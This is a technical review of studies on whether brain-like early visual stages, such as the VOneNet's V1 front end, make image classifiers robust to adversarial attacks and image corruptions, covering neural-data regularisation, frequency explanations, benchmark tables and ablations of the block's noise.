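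Kong and colleagues also tested a theory that Carsen Stringer and colleagues had developed from recordings in mice. Suppose that a computer splits a population's responses into independent components and ranks them by variance, and that the variance of the $n$-th component falls off as

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, so much of the population's activity encodes fine detail that a tiny change in the image can cause an arbitrarily large change in the response. In both mouse and macaque V1, $\alpha$ was at least about 1. It was much lower in the networks, even after adversarial training, though this training generally raised it within a given architecture. Across all 40 networks, $\alpha$ was only weakly related to robustness (r = 0.36), and the relationship disappeared when each network's most V1-like layer was chosen with a different form of regression. The theory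 may be right about V1, but it explains little of the difference in robustness among these networks.

There are also reasons to be cautious about V1 prediction scores. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that adversarial training improves the match to early visual cortex. But it also found that trained networks predicted V1 only slightly better than networks with random weights, and that networks with the same prediction error could organise their responses quite differently. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) reports that adversarial training greatly improved a network's predictions of V1 responses, while its units' tuning became less like that of V1 neurons.

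Reverse causation accounts for the adversarially trained networks at the top of the 2020 correlation. It is a poor explanation for the correlation of 0.73 among the other 27 networks, because nobody had trained them to withstand attacks. The direct way to test whether resembling V1 makes a network robust is to make a network more like V1 and then attack it.

### Training networks to imitate V1

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, had done this with mice a year before the VOneNet. They showed the animals 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time. For each pair of photographs they calculated how similar the two patterns of neural activity were. They then trained a ResNet18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures while also reproducing those similarities:

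$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\Big[\operatorname{arctanh}\big(S_{ij}^{\text{CNN}}\big)-\operatorname{arctanh}\big(S_{ij}^{\text{neural}}\big)\Big]^2$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity, from −1 to 1, between the responses to photographs $i$ and $j$, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight training gives to matching the mouse's similarities. If two photographs evoke nearly the same activity in the mouse, the penalty increases when the network represents them very differently. Because the penalty compares similarities between photographs, the network doesn't have to copy individual neurons.

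Because the raw recordings were too noisy, Li and colleagues first trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses, then computed the similarities from its cleaner predictions. With these similarities, accuracy at the highest level of Gaussian noise was about 50%, compared with 20% for an ordinary ResNet18. Similarities computed directly from the recordings did not produce this improvement.

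They used two white-box attacks, PGD under L∞ and a gradient-based boundary attack under L2, which moves along the border between two categories looking for the point closest to the original image. They tuned the step sizes for each network and recorded the smallest change that fooled it, so a larger value means greater robustness.

| What the network imitated | Median smallest change, L∞ | In grey levels | Median smallest change, L2 |
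|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| features of another trained network (VGG19) | 0.0028 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| mouse V1 similarities | 0.0034 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The network trained on mouse V1 similarities did best, but shuffled similarities still produced about half of the gain, even though shuffling destroys all information about which photographs look alike to a mouse. Some of the benefit must therefore come from giving the network an extra task of almost any kind. The whole effect is also small compared with that of adversarial training, for which Li and colleagues give a figure of 0.029, more than eight times that of the mouse-trained network.

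Safarani, Nix and colleagues (*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, 2021) recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques as they viewed about 24,000 photographs. They then trained a VGG19 network on two tasks that shared its early layers: sorting small greyscale photographs into 200 categories and predicting V1 responses. As in the mouse study, the target responses were a model's predictions rather than the raw recordings.

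On 14 of the ImageNet-C corruptions, the monkey-trained network averaged 118% of an ordinary network's accuracy. A control trained on the same responses, shuffled across images, scored 98%, so here the extra task alone did not help. Training on the raw recordings gave 109%. The monkey-trained network's gains were on nine of the 14 corruptions, in the noise, blur and digital groups, but not on weather corruptions. Accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%. Among the monkey-trained networks, those that predicted V1 better were also more robust, even after allowing for differences in clean accuracy.

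Safarani and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) attacked both the mouse-trained and the monkey-trained network in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, again with boundary attacks and PGD. The average change needed to fool the mouse-trained network was 3.09 grey levels, against 1.34 for its baseline. For the monkey-trained network it was 2.64, against 1.93. These figures are not comparable with those from 2019, because the later attacks had to make the network assign each picture to one preselected wrong category, which takes a larger change. Both networks were harder to fool than their baselines, but the average change needed was still well below the eight grey levels usually allowed in attacks on CIFAR-10.

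### Low spatial frequencies as a common cause

Training on mouse recordings improves robustness more than training on monkey recordings, which is odd because mice see so poorly. Li and colleagues (2023) suggest that the poor eyesight is the reason. They hypothesize that robust networks rely on low spatial frequencies, the coarse light and dark structure of a picture, and that a network trained to imitate V1 learns to rely on them too. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so an attacker needs a larger change to fool a network that relies on coarse structure than one that relies on fine detail.

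They tested the preference with hybrid images, which combine the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another, such as a blurred ship overlaid with the outlines and texture of a frog. They varied the spatial frequency that separated coarse from fine until a network was equally likely to report either picture. This frequency was 0.53 of the highest that the pixels can represent for the ordinary ResNet18 and 0.37 for the mouse-trained network, which means that the mouse-trained network needed less coarse structure to favour the picture it came from. The shift for the monkey-trained network was smaller, from 0.43 to 0.38.

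A rough calculation accounts for the difference between the species:

- Mouse V1 neurons prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree, and the pictures were 67.5 degrees high, which gives 2.7 cycles per picture.
- Macaque V1 neurons prefer about 2.43 cycles per degree, and the pictures spanned 6.7 degrees, which gives 16.3 cycles per picture.

A network that imitates the mouse therefore learns from a much blurrier view of the same kind of photograph.

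If robustness depends on coarse structure, a network should be able to gain it without neural data. Li and colleagues put a fixed Gaussian blur in front of a ResNet18 and trained the network on CIFAR-10. The blur alone made it more robust to both attacks and corruptions. Nine published networks trained to resist attacks or corruptions also favoured low frequencies.

Kong and colleagues had reached a similar view by showing each network 1,000 Gabor patterns and noting which frequency each unit preferred. Ordinary networks had far more units tuned to the highest frequencies than macaque V1 does, and robust networks had fewer of them. The closer a network's range of preferred frequencies came to that of V1, the more accurate the network was under attack (r = 0.54) and the better it predicted V1 responses (r = 0.66).

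A common cause would produce this pattern, but frequency preference seems to explain only part of it. If it were the only link between robustness and V1 prediction, the two would correlate at about 0.54 × 0.66, or 0.36. Kong and colleagues observed 0.77. Their frequency score is a crude measure, which would make the expected figure too low, but it would have to be very crude to explain the whole difference.

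Other evidence supports this. Safarani and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the responses of their monkey-trained network, and found that the network suppressed noise and emphasised edges in a way that frequency filtering did not reproduce. Li and colleagues found that blur explained robustness less well on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and that too much blur lowered accuracy on corrupted images. They nevertheless argue that the VOneBlock's Gabor filters work much like their blur layer, which is plausible because the block has no filters for the finest detail. But they did not test the VOneNet, because they studied only networks without internal noise.

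Another result makes it harder to attribute the robustness of the mouse-trained networks to the neural data. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the mouse V1 similarities between pairs of photographs correlate at 0.83 with the similarities between their pixels. They replaced the neural targets with targets computed only from pixels. In most of their experiments, the target was close to 1 if the pixel similarity exceeded 0.8, close to −1 if it was below −0.8, and 0 otherwise. The resulting networks matched the mouse-trained ones under Gaussian noise and under a boundary attack that uses only the network's decisions. Both kinds of network failed against SimBA, a black-box attack that makes one small change at a time and keeps it if the network's confidence drops.

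Attias and colleagues did not test white-box attacks, so the equivalence may not hold for such attacks. Still, a network can evidently get much of the benefit of imitating mouse V1 without using mouse data. The pixel-trained networks improved most on high-frequency corruptions, which fits the low-frequency explanation.

### Recordings from several brain areas

V1 might also be the wrong area to imitate, or not enough on its own. Its neurons respond to small local features, so their activity changes whenever the animal's gaze shifts slightly. Neurons in later areas, such as V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), tolerate such shifts better. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) therefore trained a small network, CORnet-Z, to classify CIFAR-100 pictures while matching a different layer to macaque recordings from each of the three areas. The recordings came from 166 neurons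 in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT.

They tried three ways of measuring the match, and the choice made a large difference. The first, DCCA, transforms the network's and the brain's responses so that they correlate as strongly as possible. Matching either V1 alone or all three areas with DCCA produced no significant improvement on any of 19 corruptions, while matching IT alone helped with two, pixelation and JPEG compression. The second, VICReg, pulls together the network's and the brain's responses to the same picture while keeping the responses to different pictures varied. Matching all three areas with VICReg helped with four corruptions: contrast, saturation, fog and frost. The third, InfoNCE, helped reliably only with contrast.

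Jain and colleagues compared single areas with the full set only under DCCA, where the full set had no advantage, so their experiments don't quite support their conclusion that several areas are better than one. The successful VICReg network has no V1-only counterpart, so its gains might come from the method rather than the extra areas. Shuffling the recordings made the VICReg network significantly worse on nine corruptions, which is good evidence that the content of the recordings mattered. The study didn't test adversarial attacks, and the network classified only about 45% of clean pictures correctly.

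Two other studies favour later visual areas more directly. Jain and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Dapello and others trained a deeper network to match IT recordings and reported greater adversarial robustness. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) covers 720 networks trained to predict human EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp. The gains were limited, but networks that predicted EEG better gained more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. Signals from later stages of visual processing seemed to contribute more than early ones.

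### Equal matches to V1, unequal robustness

The evidence that fits the original inference least well comes from the VOneNet itself. Dapello and colleagues measured V1 explained variance with and without the block's noise, and the two scores were very similar. Yet the noisy version was much more robust to white-box attacks. If V1 explained variance determined robustness, the two versions should have been about equally robust.

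The score does not reflect the noise because it measures how well a model predicts changes in a neuron's response from one image to another. The block's noise averages to zero, so it cannot improve these predictions, and a model without noise can score as well as one with it.

One explanation is that resemblance to V1 does produce robustness, but explained variance is an incomplete measure of resemblance because it ignores variability. Another is that noise protects a network for reasons unrelated to V1, in which case a different kind of noise in a different kind of network might work equally well. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between explained variance and robustness is far from resolved. Neural recordings alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, which also requires experiments that remove parts of the V1 model or replace them with something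 less biological.

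## The 2020 ImageNet comparison: gains under weak attacks and on corrupted images

Dapello and colleagues trained the same networks with and without the VOneBlock, the V1 front end, and tested both versions on attacked images and on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. The ResNet50 with a VOneBlock classified 51.1% of attacked images correctly, compared with 16.4% for the ordinary ResNet50. On corrupted images, it was only about one percentage point better.

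### Design of the comparison

Dapello and colleagues trained ResNet50, CORnet-S and AlexNet with and without the VOneBlock. They trained each version three times from different random starting points, which shows how much a score varies by chance.

Every network was then tested with six PGD attacks, two for each norm. Three were the weak attacks from the comparison of 30 networks, and the other three had budgets four times as large (1/255 under L∞, 0.6 under L2 and 160 under L1). Each attack took 64 steps of 1/32 of the budget, enough to cross from one edge of the permitted range to the other. The changes were computed separately for each network, so none had the advantage of being tested on images designed for a different one.

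For the VOneNets, the attacker averaged the gradient over ten noisy passes at every step, which lowered VOneResNet50's score from 52.8% to 51.1%. With this averaging, six attacks of 64 steps each on 5,000 images require about 19 million gradient computations. The corruption test needs no gradients, and Dapello and colleagues ran it on all 75 corrupted versions of all 50,000 validation images.

Dapello and colleagues also compared VOneResNet50 with two ResNet50 networks that other groups had trained to be robust. One had gone through adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 4/255. They chose it from a public collection because it did best on their combined benchmark.

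The other came from Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, and held the record on ImageNet-C for a single method. A small second network learns to generate noise that confuses the recognition network as much as possible, while the recognition network learns to classify pictures correctly despite it. The noise can form patterns up to 3 pixels across. The generator learns one kind of noise that disrupts recognition across all pictures, whereas PGD tailors a change to each one. Each training batch was 45% noisy pictures, 25% clean pictures and 30% stylised pictures, which keep the shapes of a photograph but take their textures from a painting.

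### An 18-point gain, nearly all from the attacks

| Network | Six attacks (%) | Corruptions (%) | Clean (%) | Mean of attacks and corruptions (%) | Mean of all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 | 27.6 | 43.6 |
| Adversarial training | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 | 42.3 | 49.0 |
| Adversarial noise and stylised images | 17.3 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 | 45.6 | 54.3 |

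The abstract of the 2020 work gives the VOneNet's advantage over the ordinary network as 18%, which is the difference between 45.6 and 27.6 percentage points. Each half of the benchmark contributes half of its own gain to that average:

$$\frac{51.1-16.4}{2}+\frac{40.0-38.8}{2}=17.35+0.6\approx 18$$

About 97% of the improvement therefore comes from better accuracy under attack. The gain on corruptions is probably real, since repeated training runs differed by only about 0.3 points, but it is small. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Dapello and colleagues called this gain marginal and the results "a bit overstated".

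The same referee objected that accuracy on clean images had dropped substantially, while Dapello and colleagues described it as largely intact. It fell by 3.9 percentage points, or 39 extra mistakes per thousand clean images. How much this matters depends on what the network is used for. An operator who expects few attacks would accept lower accuracy on clean images, which are most of what the network sees, in exchange for protection that is seldom needed.

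The measurements have held up. In 2025, Piper and colleagues trained a slightly modified VOneResNet50 that scored 50.5% on the same six attacks, 40.4% on corruptions and 72.9% on clean images.

### Results by attack and by back-end

VOneResNet50 improved under all three norms:

| Norm | Accuracy under the weaker attack (%) | Accuracy under the stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 61.9 | 30.3 |
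| L2 | 65.3 | 44.3 |
| L1 | 64.2 | 40.4 |

In Piper and colleagues' figures for the same budgets, an ordinary ResNet50 scores between 23% and 37% under the weaker attacks and below 2% under the stronger ones. The V1 front end therefore makes a more striking difference under the stronger attacks.

MIT News' *Neuroscientists find a way to make object-recognition models perform better* reported that the V1 layer made three networks about four times more resistant to mistakes on attacked images. The factor of four refers to the size of the change made to the image, not the number of mistakes. VOneResNet50 does about as well against a given budget as ResNet50 does against a budget a quarter of the size. For example, VOneResNet50 scored 44.3% at an L2 budget of 0.6, and Piper and colleagues' ResNet50 scored 37.2% at 0.15. Averaged over the six attacks, the V1 layer reduced ResNet50's error rate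 from 83.6% to 48.9%, a little over two fifths fewer mistakes.

CORnet-S and AlexNet also became more accurate under both the weaker and the stronger attacks when Dapello and colleagues gave them the VOneBlock. The three networks have little in common after the first stage, so this is good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on a peculiarity of ResNet50. However, the comparison on ImageNet-C covered only ResNet50, so the 2020 results don't establish that other networks would also improve slightly on corrupted images.

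### The fifteen corruptions

The VOneBlock has large effects on performance under several corruptions, but some are gains and others are losses, so the average gain is only 1.2 points.

| Corruption | ResNet50 (%) | VOneResNet50 (%) | Change (points) | Adversarial training (%) | Adversarial noise and stylised images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.6 | 34.6 | +5.0 | 23.6 | 61.6 |
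| Shot noise | 27.9 | 33.4 | +5.5 | 22.3 | 60.7 |
| Impulse noise | 24.5 | 31.9 | +7.4 | 14.8 | 59.9 |
| Defocus blur | 38.8 | 37.8 | −1.0 | 24.4 | 41.5 |
| Glass blur | 26.1 | 35.7 | +9.6 | 34.3 | 38.6 |
| Motion blur | 37.9 | 37.4 | −0.5 | 33.2 | 46.0 |
| Zoom blur | 34.5 | 34.0 | −0.5 | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| Snow | 30.1 | 25.2 | −4.9 | 29.5 | 47.7 |
| Frost | 36.7 | 36.8 | +0.1 | 31.2 | 52.2 |
| Fog | 43.6 | 30.1 | −13.5 | 8.4 | 54.9 |
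| Brightness | 66.8 | 62.4 | −4.4 | 54.1 | 68.2 |
| Contrast | 38.8 | 28.5 | −10.3 | 10.2 | 49.3 |
| Elastic transformation | 44.8 | 48.7 | +3.9 | 48.4 | 52.7 |
| Pixelation | 47.0 | 63.3 | +16.3 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| JPEG compression | 55.1 | 61.0 | +5.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

VOneResNet50 did better than the ordinary network on seven corruptions, worse on seven, and the same on frost. Its largest gain was on pixelation, but the exact size of that gain is uncertain because the ordinary network's pixelation score varied unusually widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 2.7 points). VOneResNet50 also did clearly better on glass blur, JPEG compression and all three kinds of noise.

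Dapello and colleagues summarise these results as gains on noise, blur and digital corruptions but not on weather. This is true of the group averages, but the blur gain comes entirely from glass blur, so a VOneNet would be no better than an ordinary network at classifying photos from an out-of-focus or moving camera. The digital group likewise combines the best result in the table, pixelation, with one of the worst, contrast.

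The overall gain also depends on the mix of corruptions in the benchmark. Without the three kinds of noise, both networks average 41.7% on the remaining twelve types. A benchmark with more kinds of fog and fewer kinds of noise would have put the ordinary network ahead. ImageNet-C's mix was not designed to match how often each corruption occurs in practice, so an average difference this small is weak evidence about which network would do better outdoors.

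VOneResNet50 is 3.9 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet50 on clean images, which accounts for most of its deficit on snow and nearly all of it on brightness. This gap does not explain most of the deficit on fog or contrast. Relative to clean images, fog lowers ResNet50's accuracy by 32 points and VOneResNet50's by nearly 42. Ablation experiments showed that the block's noise causes most of the extra loss.

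The same adjustment makes the average result look better for the VOneNet. From clean to corrupted images, accuracy fell by 36.8 points for ResNet50 and 31.7 for VOneResNet50. Hendrycks and Dietterich had warned that a network can score well on corrupted images merely because it is accurate on clean ones. Here, lower clean accuracy instead hid some of the VOneNet's improvement. The smaller fall is relevant to whether a V1 stage makes recognition more stable. Raw accuracy matters more to someone who wants to use the network, since a network whose accuracy falls less can still be less accurate if it starts from a lower level.

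The adversarially trained network showed a similar pattern across corruptions. It also gained on glass blur, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression, and it did far worse than VOneResNet50 on fog and contrast. Rusak and colleagues found that fog and contrast also especially hurt other adversarially trained networks. The resemblance is suggestive because one network acquired its robustness from training on attacked images and the other from a fixed front end. The two differ on noise, where adversarial training made ResNet50 worse and the VOneBlock made it better.

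### The claim to beat the best defences

Dapello and colleagues also reported that VOneResNet50 outperformed the best defences of the time by 3%, comparing its mean of 45.6% with the adversarially trained network's 42.3%. VOneResNet50 did not have the highest score in either half of the benchmark. Under attack, the adversarially trained network was 1.2 points ahead, but this is not much more than the sampling error with 5,000 images, so a tie is a fairer description. On corruptions, the network trained with noise and stylised images was 12.6 points ahead and beat VOneResNet50 on every type except pixelation and JPEG compression.

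VOneResNet50 scored highest overall because each competing model did well on only one kind of perturbation. Its lead over the adversarially trained model comes from corrupted images, on which it scored 7.7 points higher. Only 1.2 of those points are an improvement on the ordinary ResNet50, and the other 6.5 reflect how far adversarial training had lowered accuracy below the ordinary network's. About a third of the 7.7-point difference comes from the fog and contrast corruptions, on which VOneResNet50 was much worse than the ordinary network.

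Equal weighting of the two halves is arbitrary, but the ranking doesn't depend on it much. If attacks make up a share $w$ of the score and corruptions the rest, VOneResNet50 stays ahead of both rivals for any $w$ between about 0.27 and 0.87. The choice of attack budgets matters more. ImageNet-C has fixed severity levels, but accuracy under attack can be almost anything between a network's clean accuracy and zero, depending on the budget, so the mean of the two also depends on the budget.

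Dapello and colleagues needed small perturbation budgets to tell ordinary networks apart, but small budgets also favour a defence that gives moderate protection and loses little clean accuracy. Su and Kempe, who tested VOneBlocks on CIFAR-10, attributed the favourable comparison with adversarial training to the use of attacks at one sixteenth of the standard strength. That fraction is correct for the weaker L∞ attack, if the standard is the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, but the stronger L∞ attack was at one quarter. When Piper and colleagues added six larger attacks to the original ones, adversarial training led by 31.3% to 26.1%.

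The adversarially trained network was also poorly matched to the test. It had been trained against L∞ changes four to sixteen times as large as those in the test, which lowered its clean accuracy by 13 points. Under such weak attacks, an adversarially trained network scores only slightly below its clean accuracy, so its clean accuracy limits its score. For example, Rusak and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 60.5% on clean images and 58.5% at an L∞ budget of 0.001, almost the same as the weaker L∞ attack's 1/1020. Across the six attacks, the network in the 2020 comparison kept 84% of its clean accuracy and VOneResNet50 kept 71%.

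A network trained against smaller changes would have been a harder comparison. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) lists the clean accuracy of ResNet50 after adversarial training at several L∞ budgets. It was 63.9% at 4/255 but 72.1% at 1/255, slightly higher than VOneResNet50's. If the network trained at 1/255 kept three quarters of its accuracy under the six attacks, it would score 54% and overtake VOneResNet50 on that half of the benchmark. The combined ranking would then depend on its accuracy on corruptions, which might also be higher, since milder training reduces clean accuracy less. Dapello and colleagues could hardly have included this network from the start, because it appeared about a month after the first version of their work, and they did pick the best of the adversarially trained networks they had. Still, the 3-point lead is over only one form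 of adversarial training, and a strong version of the claim would need a comparison with a network trained for the budgets in the test.

On corruptions alone, VOneResNet50 was not competitive even in 2020. It scored 40.0%, compared with the 39.2% that Rusak and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet50. They measured higher scores for four other methods: 41.4% for adding an anti-aliasing step, 45.2% for training on stylised images, 46.4% for simply adding speckle noise to the training images, and 48.3% for AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of image alterations.

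Another NeurIPS referee raised a more basic objection to the combined score. The correlation that led to the VOneNet concerned only attacks. The referee argued that if similarity to V1 does not also correlate with robustness to corruptions, averaging the two scores obscures the phenomenon that needs explaining. Dapello and colleagues agreed that corruption scores generally do not correlate with similarity to V1. They defended including them, arguing that robustness to invisible changes should not come at the expense of robustness to degradations that people handle easily. That is a good reason to report both scores, as their main table does, but a weaker reason to lead with the average.

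### The case for the VOneNet

The rivals' drawbacks strengthen the case for VOneResNet50, which was the only one of the three models to improve substantially under attack without losing average accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 13.2 points on clean images and 6.5 points on corrupted ones. Training with noise and stylised images left ResNet50 almost as vulnerable to attack as before, with 17.3% accuracy. A related version, trained on noise without stylised images, did somewhat better in Rusak and colleagues' own test at the 0.001 budget, with 28.6% accuracy against 18.1% for an ordinary network.

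VOneResNet50 was not trained on attacked or corrupted images, but Dapello and colleagues found that it was more accurate than the adversarially trained network over a considerable range of attack budgets, particularly for the L1 norm. Adversarial training under L∞ prepares a network for small changes to every pixel, whereas an L1 budget lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. The VOneBlock was not designed for any particular norm, and its benefits were more even across norms.

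A VOneNet also needs only ordinary training, which MIT News presented as one of its advantages over the best existing defence. The adversarially trained networks in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* needed three attack steps for every batch of pictures, which roughly quadruples the computation needed for training, and the noise method has to train a generator alongside the main network. The VOneNet's block does add some computation, since its large filters take about 1.5 billion multiplications per picture, roughly 13 times as many as the layer they replace in ResNet50.

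A VOneNet changes the network's architecture, so it can also be trained with methods designed to improve robustness. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues suggested that the gains from the two approaches might add up but did not test this. Piper and colleagues later tested it with PRIME, a newer method that trains on varied image alterations, and found that the combination was more robust than PRIME alone.

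## Ablation experiments: which parts of the V1 model produce the gains

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a system and measure what changes. Dapello and colleagues made six altered versions of the VOneBlock, trained a new VOneResNet50 with each version three times, and repeated the tests on attacked and corrupted images. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 percentage points, while no other change lowered it by more than 4.5.

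### Six altered versions of the block

All six versions kept 512 channels, so a smaller front end can't explain the results. To remove the complex cells, for example, Dapello and colleagues replaced them with simple cells. In one version, they left out every filter that prefers spatial frequencies above 2 cycles per degree, and in another, every filter that prefers frequencies below that. They also built a version with filter parameters drawn uniformly from the same ranges, ignoring how common each value is in V1.

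The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the full model's 51.1% under attack, 40.0% on corrupted images and 71.7% on clean ones.

| Change to the block | Attacks | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
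| Filter parameters drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Without noise, the network classified 20.5% of attacked images correctly, only about 4 points more than an ordinary ResNet50. Under the three stronger attacks, its accuracy averaged about 3%, compared with 38% for the full model. The V1 filters and cell types alone therefore give almost no protection against those attacks.

The noise lowers overall accuracy on corrupted images. The noise-free version scored 41.5%, which is 2.7 points above ResNet50, while the full model is only 1.2 points above it. Most of the difference comes from fog (+12.0 points without noise) and contrast (+10.0). The full model fell furthest below ResNet50 on these two corruptions, and removing the noise almost closes both gaps. However, the noise improves accuracy on glass blur, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transformation by 2.8 to 5.5 points.

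How the noise scales probably explains the trouble with fog and contrast. Both corruptions make edges fainter, which lowers the response of every Gabor filter, but the noise shrinks more slowly than the response. With the block's standard settings, a neuron with an average response has a signal about 0.44 times its noise. If the contrast drops to a quarter, so does the signal, and the ratio falls to 0.17. In a network without noise, a faint response carries as much information as a strong one, and later layers can amplify it.

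Removing the high-frequency filters raised accuracy by about 7 points on each of the three kinds of image noise, by 11.5 on glass blur, and by 4 to 6 on the other blurs. This makes sense because noise and blur mostly spoil fine detail. The same change lowered accuracy by 9.5 points on fog and by about 5 each on brightness, contrast and JPEG compression.

Removing these filters lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points, but clean accuracy fell roughly in proportion, so both versions keep about 71% of their clean accuracy under attack. Relying on coarser structure therefore did not change the network's relative robustness to attacks. This fits poorly with the theory that V1-like networks resist attacks because they prefer low frequencies.

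*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested that theory on networks trained to match human brain activity. The more robust of these networks also relied more on low frequencies. Shao and colleagues then induced this reliance directly by scrambling the other frequencies in some training images. The reliance became much stronger than in the brain-matched networks, but robustness to attacks improved only modestly.

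They also tested a middle band, 28 to 56 cycles per image, on which human object recognition depends most. Training networks to prefer this band did not make them more robust, and sometimes made them less so. The VOneBlock's "high" frequencies, 2 to 5.6 cycles per degree, are equivalent to 16 to 45 cycles per image, so they lie partly in this band and well below the maximum of 112 for an image 224 pixels wide.

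The two cell types matter for different perturbations. Without simple cells, accuracy fell on all fifteen corruptions, most on frost (−9.0 points). Complex cells respond equally to a light bar on a dark background and a dark bar on a light one, so a block with only complex cells loses that distinction. This may explain the 2-point drop on clean images, but not why the drop on corrupted images is more than twice as large. Without complex cells, accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points under each of the stronger attacks and by less than 2 under each weaker one. Complex cells may help because their responses change little when an edge shifts slightly, though the experiment doesn't test this.

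Removing the noise lowered the model's combined score, the mean of its scores on attacks and corruptions, by 14.6 points. The other changes lowered it by 0.4 to 3.4 points, and the drop from uniform sampling was not statistically significant. Three of the six altered blocks did better than the original on corrupted images, despite being less like V1. Dapello and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all the components contribute to robustness and work in synergy.

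### Noise with and without the V1 filters

Since removing the noise does so much damage, noise alone might be enough to produce the gains. Dapello and colleagues tested this by adding V1 noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, during both training and testing. They first rescaled the block's responses to match the activity of V1 neurons, as in the VOneBlock.

The noisy ResNet50 was considerably more robust than the ordinary one, but it achieved less than half of the VOneResNet50's gain. Dapello and colleagues also report that noise contributes more than twice as much when the V1 filters are present, which puts an upper limit on the missing entry in this table of combined scores:

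| First stage | Without noise (%) | With V1 noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50's own | 27.6 | below about 35 |
| V1 filters and cell types | 31.0 | 45.6 |

The V1 filters alone add 3.4 points, and noise alone adds at most about 7. If the two effects were additive, the full model would score at most about 38%, so at least 7 points of its 18-point gain come from combining the two.

This is good evidence for an interaction, but it doesn't show that the interaction depends on resemblance to V1. Other differences between the two first stages, such as filter size, might change how noise affects the network.

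### Switching the noise off after training

Noise could protect a network by forcing the later layers to learn features that small changes do not disturb, or by interfering with the attack itself. To separate these effects, Dapello and colleagues trained VOneResNet50 with noise, then switched the noise off both while they computed the attack and while the network classified the attacked images.

More than half of the 34.7-point gain under attack remained, so the network must still have scored at least 33.7%, compared with 20.5% for the version that never had noise. The two networks have the same architecture and neither is noisy during the test, so the difference of at least 13 points must come from the weights that the later layers learned.

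This result also rules out the simplest form of gradient masking for that part of the gain, because with the noise off, every pass gives the same gradient and random variation can't mislead the attacker. Dapello and colleagues tried a white-box boundary attack on the network without noise and found nearly the same accuracy as with PGD.

Training with noise does not always have this effect. The network that Rusak and colleagues trained with adversarial noise on its input pixels was almost as vulnerable to attack as an ordinary ResNet50. That noise differed from the V1 model's in both type and location, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

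The rest of the gain depends on noise during the test. Part of it may be real protection, if the noise masks small changes before they reach the later layers. Part may also come from the noise making the attacker's gradients inaccurate, even though the attacker averaged ten gradients at each step. This experiment does not separate these two effects.

### Why training with noise can reduce sensitivity

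A short derivation shows how noise could lead the later layers to learn more robust weights. Let $h$ be the VOneBlock's responses to an image before noise, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the noise on neuron $i$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$. If the noise is small, the loss is approximately

$$L(h+\varepsilon)\approx L(h)+\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\,\varepsilon_i+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$$

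Training minimises the average of this over many draws of the noise. The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. The noise is also independent across neurons, so only the terms with $i=j$ survive in the last sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[L(h+\varepsilon)\big]\approx L(h)+\frac12\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i^2}$$

Training with noise is therefore roughly the same as training without it and adding a penalty on the curvature of the loss. The curvature has a simple form if the network uses the standard classification loss (cross-entropy) and its later layers consist of weighted sums and rectification. Let $f_c$ be the network's score for category $c$, $p_c$ the probability it assigns to that category, and $s_{ci}=\partial f_c/\partial h_i$ the sensitivity of the score to neuron $i$. Then, away from the points where a rectified response switches on or off,

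$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i^2}=\sum_c p_c\,s_{ci}^2-\Big(\sum_c p_c\,s_{ci}\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the sensitivities across categories, so it is never negative. It is large when a small change in one neuron shifts the categories' scores by very different amounts.

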